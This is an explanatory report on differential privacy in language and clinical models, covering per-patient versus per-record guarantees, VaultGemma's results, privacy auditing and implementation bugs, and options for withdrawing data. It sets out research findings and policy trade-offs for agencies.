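The developer decides what counts as one record, and this choice can matter more than the value of ε. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that most tests on language models protect each piece of text separately, which gives people uneven protection if some contribute more text than others.

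If a tax model is trained with ε = 1 for each return, someone who has filed ten returns is only guaranteed ε = 10, which allows their data to change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000. For a patient with 300 hospital visits, a limit of ε = 1 per visit guarantees practically nothing. Such a patient is also likely to be seriously ill, so the people with the most sensitive records may have the least protection.

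Chua and colleagues studied two ways to protect all of a person's records together. The first applies the household calculation in reverse, so the developer caps the number of records per person, say at ten, and trains at ε = 0.2 per record to give each person ε = 2. In the second, the developer picks people instead of records for each batch, combines each person's gradients into one and clips the result. Both methods need an index of which records belong to whom, as retraining does.

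### VaultGemma

Google has trained a whole language model this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model, which has one billion weights and which Google released for anyone to download. Its privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Google trained it on 2,048 chips, in batches of about 518,000 sequences.

The guarantee covers a few pages of text, so it is much weaker for a person described on many pages. Repetition also weakens it, because the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and Google counted each copy as a separate unit. For a text that appeared seven times, the limit is ε = 14, a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million.

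The table compares the model's scores, in per cent, with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and a somewhat larger OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Private training may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

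In return, Google found no memorisation. It prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages, and the model never produced the text that followed, even allowing for small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model it tested reproduced some passages.

### What a private model doesn't learn

By design, a model trained with a strict limit on each record's influence can't learn a fact that appears in only one record, but it may invent something instead. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On recent science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training ended before those articles existed.

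Fine-tuning had a similar problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on new articles about AI raised the accuracy of a six-billion-weight model from 32.9% to 37.7%. When fine-tuned with ε = 8, the model scored 31.6%, so this fine-tuning had taught it nothing measurable about those topics. An agency that fine-tunes a chatbot on a few thousand case files could easily get the same result.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once per pass through the data, over 15 passes. With noise, at ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The experiment was small, and the noise would matter less with much more data, but the result is still discouraging for the study of rare diseases.

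Image models show the same trade-off. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* cites 2022 results on a standard set of small photographs. The best accuracy was about 60% at ε = 1, compared with over 99% without privacy protection. Accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8.

### Patients who meet the model again

Recent work on health records gives patients another reason to care what a model retains about them. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) compared, for each patient, 100 models trained on that patient's earlier records with 100 trained without them. If the patient had since developed a new condition, the models trained on the earlier records were more likely to miss it.

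Most changes were small, though some predictions moved by more than 70 percentage points. Knolle and colleagues call the number of missed diagnoses modest, and they simulated the diagnoses without doctors. But a patient might reasonably want her old, healthy records out of a model that will read her next heart trace.

They then tried differential privacy on two collections of heart traces, one from about 160,000 patients and the other from 1.8 million. When they protected each trace separately, predictions for many returning patients still changed detectably, even at ε = 1. When they protected each patient instead, they found at most two affected later traces in the smaller collection and none in the larger, even at ε = 1,000.

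An ε of 1,000 guarantees nothing in theory, so per-patient training protected these patients far better than it was guaranteed to. However, at that setting the researchers could still detect an effect on 74,070 of the smaller collection's own training records.

Private training made diagnosis less accurate, but these experiments probably overstate the loss. To protect patients, the researchers kept only each person's latest trace, which meant discarding about 70% of the training data. They warn that duplicate entries and similarities between relatives can weaken the protection.

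*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, shows why a limit on the worst case is useful. Membership inference did little better than guessing on average but was almost always right about a few patients. In emergency department data, the share of patients insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset. At ε = 1 per record, some patients were easier to detect than the limit for a single record would allow.

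### Testing the guarantee

An auditor can test a claimed ε with canaries. Differential privacy limits every membership test, so that

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Turned round, this gives the smallest ε that is compatible with a test result:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Suppose a developer claims ε = 2, and the auditor's test catches 10% of the planted canaries at a 1% false positive rate. If there were enough canaries to rule out luck, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, so the claim is false. If the test catches only 5%, ε must be at least 1.6, so the claim may be true, or the test may be too weak to disprove it.

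*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* reports that researchers have measured leakage within 30% of the proven theoretical maximum, using canaries designed to be easy to detect. Typical patients' records may leak much less than these canaries, but an agency still shouldn't assume that a high ε is just a cautious estimate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) sets three aims for these tests: they should be efficient, cover the whole system and produce estimates close to the true leakage. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improves the tests that need only one training run by using the strength of each canary's signal instead of reducing it to a yes or no, as earlier versions did.

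Software errors are a more ordinary danger. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations of their guarantees. Their tool runs the software once and saves the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the software again with one person's data changed, reusing the saved outputs. If any value that should depend only on those outputs still changes, the software has leaked something about that person. The tool can also identify the faulty step, which a canary test can't.

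Even the proofs can describe a slightly different program from the one that runs. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that many proofs cover only the noisy total in step 3 above and ignore the division in step 4. Some programs divide by the actual number of records in the batch, which is one higher if Mei Lin is in it. Dividing by the higher number makes the noise on every weight very slightly smaller, and someone who sees the noise on enough weights can measure the difference.

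Wang and colleagues tested four implementations, three of which used Meta's widely used Opacus library. All four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. They tested single training steps on small datasets, so the effect on a finished national model is uncertain. Dividing by a fixed number that doesn't depend on the data avoids the extra leakage.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations that have to judge such claims. It gives the example of a vendor who says that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. The guidelines arrange the things to check as a pyramid. The value of ε and the unit of protection are at the top, and they depend on correct software and the security of the raw data below. An agency following this advice would ask a vendor who offered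 "ε = 2" whether that applied to each visit or each patient, what δ was, who had tested the code and who could still read the original records.

### Does a limit satisfy someone who withdraws?

If Mei Lin wants to withdraw because she fears exposure, a strict guarantee for each patient gives her most of what she wants. The insurer can delete the training copy of her record, leave her out of the next version and keep using the current model in the meantime. How well this protects her depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, her record could have changed the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. At ε = 2, it could have changed it sevenfold, which still protects her against a stranger with a vague suspicion, but much less than never having been in the data would.

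If she objects to the insurer using her record at all, limiting the record's influence on the model doesn't resolve her objection. She may not want to help a company she distrusts build a product, and the developer has used her record whether ε is 0.1 or 100. The guarantee could even weaken her legal position. A developer could cite it as evidence that the model is anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's test, and she would have no right to demand changes to an anonymous model. The test requires the likelihood of extracting her data to be "insignificant", but nobody has settled what value of ε would meet that standard.

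Differential privacy also can't cover the recall of a whole dataset. If 1,000 patients withdraw together, the limit on their combined influence is ε = 2,000, which is too loose to be useful. This is unavoidable, because a model that had learned nothing from any large group of patients would be useless. An agency that might have to recall a whole dataset would do better to train a separate module for each data source, so that it can drop the module if the data is recalled.

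A developer can't add the guarantee of differential privacy to a finished model. NHS England would have to train Foresight again to get it. Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy protects only the fine-tuning data, as *VaultGemma* points out, and leaves in place whatever the model had already memorised.

### Alternatives that are easier to undo

An agency can also choose a system in which less needs undoing.

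| Arrangement | If one person withdraws | If the agency recalls everything | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private model | Leave her out of the next version | Delete every copy of the model | Accuracy, especially for rare cases |
| Retrieval with access controls | Delete her files, index entries and logs | Shut down the search system and delete its copies | The model learns no patterns from the records |
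| Model kept in a secure environment | Retrain, then delete the old copies in one place | Delete the model, though released findings remain | Doctors and officials elsewhere can't run the model |
| Synthetic records | Make a new set without her | Delete the generator and any unreleased sets | Less detail, and old sets stay in circulation |

**Retrieval** suits work on individual cases. A benefits officer who needs to know why a colleague refused a claim needs that claim's file, and training the model on a million other files would add little. A model that only retrieves records can't forecast disease from patterns in millions of medical histories, because it hasn't trained on them.

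Adding differential privacy to retrieval has worked badly so far. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the scores that a search program uses to decide which entries match a question. Ordinary retrieval raised one model's accuracy from about 46% to 55%. With ε = 1, accuracy fell to 39%, which is worse than with no retrieval. It recovered to 55% only at ε = 100, where the privacy guarantee is too weak to be meaningful. Each further question also uses up more of the privacy limit, so protection has to come mainly from access controls.

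**Keeping the model in a secure environment**, as NHS England does with Foresight, lets researchers train on full records without adding noise to the training. They can take out only findings that staff have checked. Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when applied to these findings than to a whole model. Suppose researchers want to publish that 12,000 patients had a stroke after Covid. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by one, so at ε = 1 the noise is within three patients 95% of the time, which is negligible in a count of that size.

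Confining a model doesn't stop it from revealing one patient's details to staff treating another. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, imagine a doctor who accepts a suggested ending for a discharge note and unknowingly pastes in a different patient's name and telephone number. They recommend output filters only as an extra safeguard, because persistent users can bypass them.

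Hospitals sometimes propose federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the weights. This keeps the records where they are, but *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* notes that it gives no protection against attacks on the finished model. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* says training on encrypted data has the same weakness, because the model's predictions still reveal what it learned.

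**Synthetic records** let researchers work without any real patient's file. But an agency has to train the generator on real patients' records, and *Generating synthetic mixed-type longitudinal electronic health records for artificial intelligent applications* warns that a generator can memorise them or produce near-copies. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this, and the limit also applies to every dataset and model that anyone makes from its output. Rare cases are again the most likely to disappear, so synthetic records are better suited to testing software or teaching students than to studying a disease with 570 patients.

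For a national health model, the best starting point is probably to keep the model in the secure environment and publish findings from it. If the agency later wants hospitals to run the model themselves, it can train another version with a guarantee for each patient and measure how much this reduces accuracy before releasing any weights. Releasing an unprotected model first would remove that choice, because the agency could not reliably get the copies back.
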